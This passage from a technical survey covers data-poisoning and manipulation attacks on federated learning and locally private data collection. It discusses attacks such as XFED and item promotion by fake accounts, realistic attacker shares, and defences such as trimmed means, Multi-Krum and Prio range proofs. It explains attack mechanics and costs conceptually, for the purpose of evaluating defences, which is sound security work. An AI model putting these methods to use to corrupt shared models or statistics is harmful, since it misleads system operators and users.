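Most neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, although it can apply to the last layer if the others are fixed. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested whole networks. They chose a harmful update and searched for images that would produce something close to it. The match can't be perfect, because each small photograph had only 3,072 adjustable values, far fewer than a typical network has weights. False images were less effective than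 false updates overall, but making as little as 1% of the images false could still reduce a network's accuracy to that of random guessing.

That attacker could see the current model and make new images at every training step. A user who can change only the data on a phone can normally do neither, and Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that such a user must choose the false data once, before training starts. So for neural networks, protecting the software still seems worthwhile, mainly because it hides the model from the attacker.

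### What share of clients could an attacker control?

Most research on robust rules assumes that 20 to 50% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this unrealistic for large systems. Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the realistic maximum at 0.1% of clients for attackers who only falsify data and 0.01% for those who take over the software. Two of the four authors worked at Google.

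They tested plain averaging at these shares. The handwriting task had 34,000 simulated clients, and the server picked 50 of them in each of 500 rounds. The other tasks were classifying small photographs and sorting shoppers by what they had bought.

| Task | Accuracy with no attack | 0.1% of clients use false data | 0.01% of clients send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
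| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The handwriting figures are uncertain because a later section of the same paper gives a loss of about five points for false data and only about two for false updates.

The results for false updates also make plain averaging look safer than it is, because Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy a model reached at any time during training. Their attack on plain averaging sends an enormous update, so the model stops learning as soon as the server picks one malicious client. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 picked per round, that happens about once in 200 rounds. In most runs the model would therefore have been ruined before round 500, but the reported accuracy would still be its peak from before the attack. Real systems may pick up to 5,000 clients per round, according to the paper. At that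 size, about two rounds in five would include a malicious client.

The results for simple defences are stronger evidence. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, attacks by 1% of clients lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, to see whether a small bias would build up. The attacks did not affect Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and they lowered accuracy under norm bounding by less than five points. Limiting how much data each client may contribute was also very effective against attackers who can only falsify data.

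The argument about what share of phones an attacker could realistically control rests mainly on cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and break into their software, or hijack other people's phones. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app, which might take a team of engineers. AI agents have probably reduced the engineering cost since 2021, but the attacker would still have to buy or hijack the phones.

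Because attackers pay for each phone, the share of clients they can realistically control depends on the size of the system. At $25 per phone, 0.01% of a billion clients would cost $2.5 million, but 1% of 10,000 clients would take about 100 phones and cost around $2,500. In the handwriting test, 0.01% was only three or four clients, or at most $100 worth of phones. A limit of 0.01% therefore seems reasonable for Google's keyboard but much too low for a small app.

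Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator keeps out fake accounts. If it doesn't, the attacker may not need phones, and the relevant comparison is the fake clients priced earlier at $1.

They are even less worried about federated learning among hospitals or banks. In their tests, false data from a small share of patients or customers did no damage there, even with plain averaging. To send false updates, an attacker would have to hack an institution or persuade it to break a contract. But such groups are small, so one dishonest member out of ten gives an α of 10%.

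### Attackers who never communicate

The early attacks work best when the malicious clients share information and send matching updates. On a large scale, that requires a network of hijacked devices that stay in contact, which investigators can detect and shut down. In XFED, an attack that Mouri and colleagues published in April 2026, the hijacked devices all run the same malicious program but never communicate with one another.

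Each malicious device computes an honest result from its own data and shifts it in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the shift on how much the shared model has changed in recent rounds, which roughly indicates how much honest results vary. The attack doesn't require knowledge of the server's aggregation rule or any other device's update.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each attack removed on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, when 20 of 100 clients were malicious. SignGuard groups updates by their proportions of positive and negative components and keeps the largest group. FLAME discards updates too far from the current model. Mouri and colleagues had no version of the 2020 attack for the last three rules.

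| Rule | Accuracy with no attack | XFED | 2020 attack | 2021 attack | *A Little Is Enough* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 95.0% | 81.4 | 85.2 | 17.7 | 5.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 21.3 | 13.6 | 6.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 11.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| SignGuard | 95.3% | 81.2 | – | 25.2 | 5.3 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | – | 34.1 | 11.3 |
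| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | – | 8.3 | 7.4 |

XFED did most of its damage against the newer filters. Once a false update passes such a filter, the server averages it in full, whereas a median limits its effect on every component. SignGuard and FLAME lost roughly 80 points, while the older rules lost 12 to 15, which is still serious. In other tests, XFED defeated several of the newer defences with 5% of clients. With 10,000 clients, of whom the server picked 1% per round, SignGuard lost about 22 points when 5% of clients were malicious.

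Mouri and colleagues conclude that Shejwalkar and colleagues were wrong to consider plain averaging sufficient for real systems. The objection to plain averaging seems right, but XFED doesn't refute the broader claim that simple defences are enough when the share of malicious clients is realistic. The lowest share it tested was 1%, 100 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues set for false updates, and it didn't test norm bounding by itself. XFED makes a large attack easier to run, but an attacker would still have to infect 200,000 devices to control 20% of a system with a million clients.

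Mouri and colleagues recommend FLTrust for servers that can collect a small clean dataset, but the dataset has to be balanced. On the shopping task, raising one class's share of the dataset from 10% to 70% reduced accuracy without an attack from 73.9% to 61.9% and increased the accuracy lost to XFED from 8.8 to 14.8 points. For servers without a clean dataset, they recommend Multi-Krum if fewer than 20% of clients are malicious.

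### Weak tests of defences

Many defences have looked strong because their designers tested them under easy conditions. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 papers that proposed defences and found six common weaknesses. They then retested three defences: the trimmed mean; FLDetector, which tries to identify malicious clients from their past updates; and FedRecover, which tries to repair a model after an attack. Usually, 20% of the clients in these tests were malicious.

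| Weakness | Share of papers | What Khan and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Tested only on MNIST | about 30% | With a trimmed mean, an attack cost one or two points on MNIST but up to 50 on small photographs |
| Gave clients similar data | about 50% | On pictures of clothing, accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 59% as clients' data became less alike |
| Used a slow training method | about 40% | An attack lowered MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds, but only from 98% to 96% with a method that took 50 |
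| Did not test large systems where few clients take part in each round | 76% | FLDetector and FedRecover don't suit such systems, because they need a regular history of each client's updates |
| Used simple attacks | about 40% | An attack designed for FLDetector got malicious clients past it in all but one test |
| Did not report results for individual clients | 96% | Accuracy varied widely from client to client |

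One of the weaknesses, a slow training method, makes attacks look stronger instead of defences, because it gives a small bias more rounds to build up. The other two defences also did worse on harder data. FLDetector found every malicious client on MNIST but none on a more varied set of handwriting from real people. After an attack, FedRecover left accuracy 11 points below its original level on that handwriting and 19 points below on small photographs. FedRecover may not be worth using, because in one test, retraining from scratch with the honest clients and the same amount of communication reached about 80% accuracy, compared with FedRecover's 76%.

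Khan and colleagues also tested plain averaging on text from about 342,000 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The 2020 attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious but none when the share was low. The paper gives the threshold as 5% in one place and 2% in another. The result supports the view that large systems are hard to damage, but it isn't independent evidence, because Shejwalkar and Houmansadr worked on both papers.

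XFED's main tests have some of the same weaknesses. Clients had similar data in five of the six datasets and trained for only one step per round, which probably made the attack look stronger. But XFED remained effective in further tests where Mouri and colleagues varied how much clients' data differed.

Neither side measured how many clients are malicious in a real system. Shejwalkar and colleagues took their limits of 0.01% and 0.1% from surveys of the field and discussions among experts, while Mouri and colleagues took 20% from earlier research on attacks. Both ran their experiments on public datasets, and Mouri and colleagues' attack on Google's keyboard is hypothetical. An operator who wants a better estimate could start by counting the devices that fail its software checks, although that count would miss people who feed false data to genuine software.

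## Manipulation when contributions are private

Most of the defences described so far need to inspect individual entries. A trimmed mean sorts them, Krum compares each update with its neighbours, and Arena looks for users with odd voting patterns. But many people don't want a company to inspect their browsing habits, health data or typing. Local differential privacy protects them by adding random noise to every entry before it leaves the contributor's device. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to show the collector only the total. Both make false entries harder to find, and local differential privacy also lets each one do more damage.

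### Randomised response

The simplest kind of local differential privacy is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. Suppose a company wants to know how many of a million phone users have looked up a certain illness. Each phone sends the true answer with 55% probability and the opposite answer otherwise, so a "yes" reveals little about the phone's owner. If 30% of users have looked up the illness, about 48% of the messages will be "yes" (0.30 × 55% + 0.70 × 45%). To undo the noise, the collector subtracts 45 percentage points and divides the remaining 3 by 0.1, which gives 30%.

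That division also multiplies the effect of false messages. If 1,000 attackers send "yes" from phones that would have sent "no", the share of "yes" messages rises from 48.0% to 48.1%, and the estimate rises from 30% to 31%. If the attackers instead lied about their searches and let the phones add noise as usual, the estimate would rise only to 30.1%.

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, give a general formula. They count "no" as −1 and "yes" as +1, and each phone sends the true answer with probability (1 + ε)/2. A smaller ε means more privacy. The average message is ε times the average true answer, so the collector divides by ε. Flipping m of the n messages from −1 to +1 therefore raises the estimated mean by

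2m / (εn).

With 1,000 attackers, a million users and an ε of 0.1, the mean moves by 0.02, compared with 0.002 if the attackers only lie about their data. (The share of "yes" answers moves half as far, because the mean runs from −1 to +1.)

In the standard definition, a method has privacy level ε if no message is more than e^ε times as likely to come from one person's data as from another's. In this example, ε is about 0.2, because 55/45 is about e^0.2. The exact multiplier is (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is 20 at ε = 0.1, 2.2 at ε = 1 and 1.04 at ε = 4. A large ε therefore hardly amplifies false answers to a yes-or-no question, but it gives weak privacy. At ε = 4, a "yes" message is about 55 times as likely to come from someone whose true answer is "yes" as from someone whose true answer is "no".

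Robust rules can't remove the false messages, because each one is a plain "yes", identical to about 480,000 others. The noise also helps hide the attack. Even without attackers, the estimated share has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a false rise of one point could almost be mistaken for chance.

### A limit on every protocol of this kind

A cleverer protocol would not solve the problem. Cheu and colleagues prove that if each person sends one message, no private method of estimating a yes-or-no average can guarantee an error smaller than order

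(1/ε) × (1/√n + α).

The 1/√n term is the error that the noise causes even without an attack, and the α term is the error that the attackers add. The proof relies on an earlier result that any private answer to a yes-or-no question is equivalent to randomised response followed by further processing. An attack on randomised response therefore works on every other method too. The attackers' messages make one population look like an honest population with a different average, much like the attack with two overlapping bell curves.

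The problem is worse when there are many possible answers. Suppose a company wants to know how often people type each of d words, and measures its error by adding up the errors for all the words. Attackers who only lie about their own words can cause an error of order α, while those who choose their messages freely can cause one of order α√d/ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

The √d comes from the difficulty of hiding one word among many. Suppose attackers pick a random half of a dictionary of d = 10,000 words and pretend that people type only those words. Because the noise has to make all 10,000 words look similar, a message reveals very little about whether its word is in the chosen half. The effective privacy level for that question is about ε/√d, or 0.01 when ε = 1, so each false message counts about 100 times.

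Cheu and colleagues therefore put the breakdown point at about ε/√d, which is 1% for ε = 1 and d = 10,000 words, ignoring constants. They define breakdown as the point where no protocol can guarantee a useful answer, because word frequencies can't move arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is higher for some other tasks, such as averaging model gradients of limited length or limiting the largest error in any single word's frequency, where it is of order ε, up to logarithmic factors.

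The choice of protocol still matters, because many are much more vulnerable than this limit requires. In one of the more resistant designs, the collector publicly assigns each phone a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each word. The phone finds the number for its owner's word and sends it using randomised response, so an attacker controls only one bit. In a weaker version, each phone makes up its own list and sends all of it, sometimes with every sign reversed. The two versions are equally accurate when everyone is honest, but in the weaker one an attacker can send any list, which raises the possible error to order αd/ε, or 100 times worse with 10,000 words.

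If the collector wants answers to many questions, it can publicly assign each contributor to one question at random, which spreads the attackers thinly. The guarantee for this method assumes that attackers don't know the assignments when they choose which devices to take over. If they did know, they could concentrate on the group answering a single question.

### Promoting chosen items

An attacker usually wants to promote a particular item. Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols*, note that Google used local differential privacy to collect Chrome users' homepages and Apple used it to find popular emojis. They suggest that an attacker could make a phishing page look like a popular homepage.

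They study fake accounts that send whatever messages help the target items most. In a protocol called OUE, each phone sends a list with one digit per item. The digit for the user's own item is 1 with a probability of one half, and every other digit is 1 with a probability of q = 1/(e^ε + 1). The collector corrects for the noise by subtracting q from the share of 1s for each item and dividing by ½ − q. A fake account that sends a 1 for some item therefore counts as

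(1 − q) / (½ − q)

genuine users of that item, or 3.2 users when ε = 1. It can do this for all the target items at once. With ten targets and an α of 5%, their combined estimated frequency rises by 0.05 × 10 × 3.16 = 1.58, or 158 percentage points. Fake accounts that only lied about their own item could add at most five points.

An older protocol, kRR, asks each phone to send a single item, usually a random one. With 10,000 items and ε = 1, one fake message counts as about 5,800 genuine users. (Experts recommend kRR only for short lists, of up to about ten items at this privacy level.)

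Some protocols only identify the most popular items. On all three datasets that Cao and colleagues tested, fake accounts making up 5% of users put ten randomly chosen items into the top 15. They quote prices of $0.004 to $0.03 for a Hotmail account and $0.03 to $0.50 for a phone-verified Google account. To make up 5% of users alongside a million genuine ones, an attacker would need about 52,600 fake accounts, which would cost between $210 and $26,300 at those prices.

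A gain of 158 points is impossible, since frequencies can't add up to more than 100%. Forcing the estimates to be non-negative and add up to 100% cut the gain to 46 points. Looking for suspiciously similar messages cut it to almost zero, because every fake account had sent a 1 for the same ten items. However, the two defences together still left a gain of 43 points under another protocol, OLH. In OLH, each phone picks a random rule for sorting items into a few bins, then sends the rule and a noisy bin number. Fake accounts can use many different rules that put several targets in the same bin, which probably makes them harder to spot.

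Researchers have since proposed more defences, including LDPGuard and LDPRecover, which tries to recover the true frequencies from poisoned data. But *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (2025) still calls these attacks an "imminent threat" to current systems, and researchers keep extending them to new tasks. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) describes how to choose which items to boost and calculate the probability that the attack will change a ranking. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) covers attacks on estimates of how often three people in a network all know one another.

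Detection works only when false messages form a pattern, and in a yes-or-no question they don't have to. Preventing attackers from choosing their messages seems more promising. Cheu and colleagues suggest checking that each device runs genuine software, or using cryptography to make the device add its noise correctly. Attackers could then lie only about their data, which would reduce the shift in the phone example from 0.02 to 0.002.

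### Proving that a hidden entry is in range

In Prio, a secure aggregation system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh published in 2017, each phone splits its entry between servers run by separate organisations. Suppose all sums wrap round to zero at 101, as a clock does at 12. To submit a 1, meaning "yes", a phone might send 37 to one server and 65 to the other, because 37 + 65 = 102, which wraps round to 1. On its own, each share looks like a random number. Each server adds up its shares, and adding the two sums gives the number of "yes" answers. Real systems wrap at a much larger number, so the total stays correct.

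Without a further check, a phone could submit a 5 and count as five people, and neither server would detect it. The servers therefore need to verify that the hidden entry, x, satisfies x² − x = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. Neither can calculate x² from its own share, so the phone has to supply a proof. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies a current version called Prio3. In simplified form, it works as follows.

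1. The phone chooses a straight line, f, that equals a random number at 0 and equals x at 1.
2. It calculates the curve g(z) = f(z)² − f(z) and sends each server a share of f and g.
3. The servers combine their shares of g(1), which equals x² − x and so should be zero.
4. They choose a random point, t, that the phone could not have predicted, combine their shares of f(t) and g(t), and check that g(t) = f(t)² − f(t).

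The random number in step 1 prevents f(t) from revealing x. If the phone submits a 5, the real g(1) is 20, so it has to send a false curve to pass step 3. But two different curves of this kind meet at at most two points. With about 2^64 possible values of t, the false curve almost certainly fails step 4.

The same check works for larger ranges. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey that accepts heights from 80 to 250 cm. The phone can subtract 80 from the respondent's height and write the result as a sum of numbers chosen from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 43, which total 170. It then proves that it has used each number either once or not at all.

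The servers can verify that an entry is in range, but not that it is true. Without the range check, one phone among a million could raise the average by a metre by claiming a height of 1,000 km. With it, attackers can still claim 250 cm. If the honest average is 170 cm, an α of 1% raises the average by 0.8 cm.

Prio can only compute sums, but a collector can use it to find a median. Each phone adds a 1 to one of 171 hidden counters, one per centimetre of height, and proves that it did so correctly. The collector sees the total for each height and can calculate a median or trimmed mean from those totals. If heights are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a malicious fraction α of 1% moves the median by only about 0.13 cm.

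One honest server is enough to keep entries private, but both must be honest for the result to be reliable, because either can change it by any amount. Fake accounts also remain a problem. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest authenticating users and limiting how many reports each can send, but they make authentication optional because many apps don't require a login. They also recommend proxies that hide users' internet addresses, but the servers need those addresses to apply ordinary rate limits.

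### Length limits on hidden model updates

In federated learning, a server that can't see individual updates can't shorten the long ones, so each client shortens its own update and proves that it is within a length limit. The server rejects any update without a valid proof. According to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), RoFL and ACORN do this for encrypted updates. In EIFFeL, clients help check shares of one another's updates.

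Length checks have to account for arithmetic that wraps around. In the example that wraps at 101, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which wraps to zero. A huge update could therefore appear to have zero length. PINE, a 2024 extension of the Prio approach, includes a test that rules this out.

The proofs in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) stay small because their size grows only with the logarithm of the number of model parameters. But each client also has to send a cryptographic commitment, a kind of sealed value, for every parameter. At a typical 32 bytes each, a model with a million parameters needs 32 MB of commitments, about eight times the size of the plain update. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that designers usually keep proofs simple to limit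 the work for clients.

*VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) adds accountability to PINE. Clients take part anonymously, but if one sends two updates in a round or fails the length check, a committee can link that fault to earlier ones by the same client. A separate committee can reveal who the client is only after a set number of faults. These additions take a client 2.11 milliseconds per update and the servers 3.01 milliseconds, or 1.86 when they check 1,000 updates together. Those times don't include PINE's own length check, which takes longer for larger models. VeilFL doesn't try to stop fake registrations or harmful updates within the length limit.

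A length limit alone still gives useful protection when α is small, as the earlier tests of norm bounding showed. It is a much weaker defence for a group of ten hospitals with one dishonest member. Krum and the filter algorithm compare individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

### Where these systems are in use

Apple has used Prio's checks in a system that learns which kinds of photographs people take at popular places. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* explains that without these checks, a malicious user could have poisoned the results. The system estimated frequencies for 4.5 million combinations of place and category, and since iOS 16 these estimates have helped choose the main photographs for Memories in Apple's Photos app.

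Mozilla tested Prio-based measurements in Firefox during 2022 and 2023 with Divvi Up, a service run by the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) announced that Divvi Up would run one of the two servers, so that neither organisation could see individual data.

The internet standards are nearly finished. The document by Barnes and colleagues, which specifies the cryptography, reached its 22nd draft in August 2026. The document by Geoghegan and colleagues, which specifies how phones and servers exchange messages, reached its 20th in October. The working group for the second document has agreed on the content but still has some issues to resolve. It originally planned to submit the document for publication in December 2023.

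### One yes-or-no question, two methods

The table compares the two approaches for the earlier example of a million phone users and 1,000 attackers. The comparison assumes that each Prio server adds a little random noise to the total, so that both approaches give the same level of privacy. Errors are counted in users, so an error of 10,000 is one percentage point.

| | Randomised response, 55% true answers | Prio, with noise added to the total |
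|---|---|---|
| Typical random error without an attack | 5,000 | 10 |
| Largest shift if attackers lie about their data | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Largest shift if attackers choose their messages | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| α needed to move the result by one point | 0.1% | 1% |
| Privacy requires | a phone that adds its noise correctly | at least one honest server |

Prio is far more accurate here and limits attackers to the damage they could do by lying in an ordinary survey, even if they choose their messages freely. This limit holds however many possible answers there are, so Prio's advantage grows with that number. Randomised response is easier to set up and protects people's privacy even if the collector is dishonest. If a company can find an independent organisation to run the second server, Prio seems the better choice whenever somebody might want to manipulate the result.
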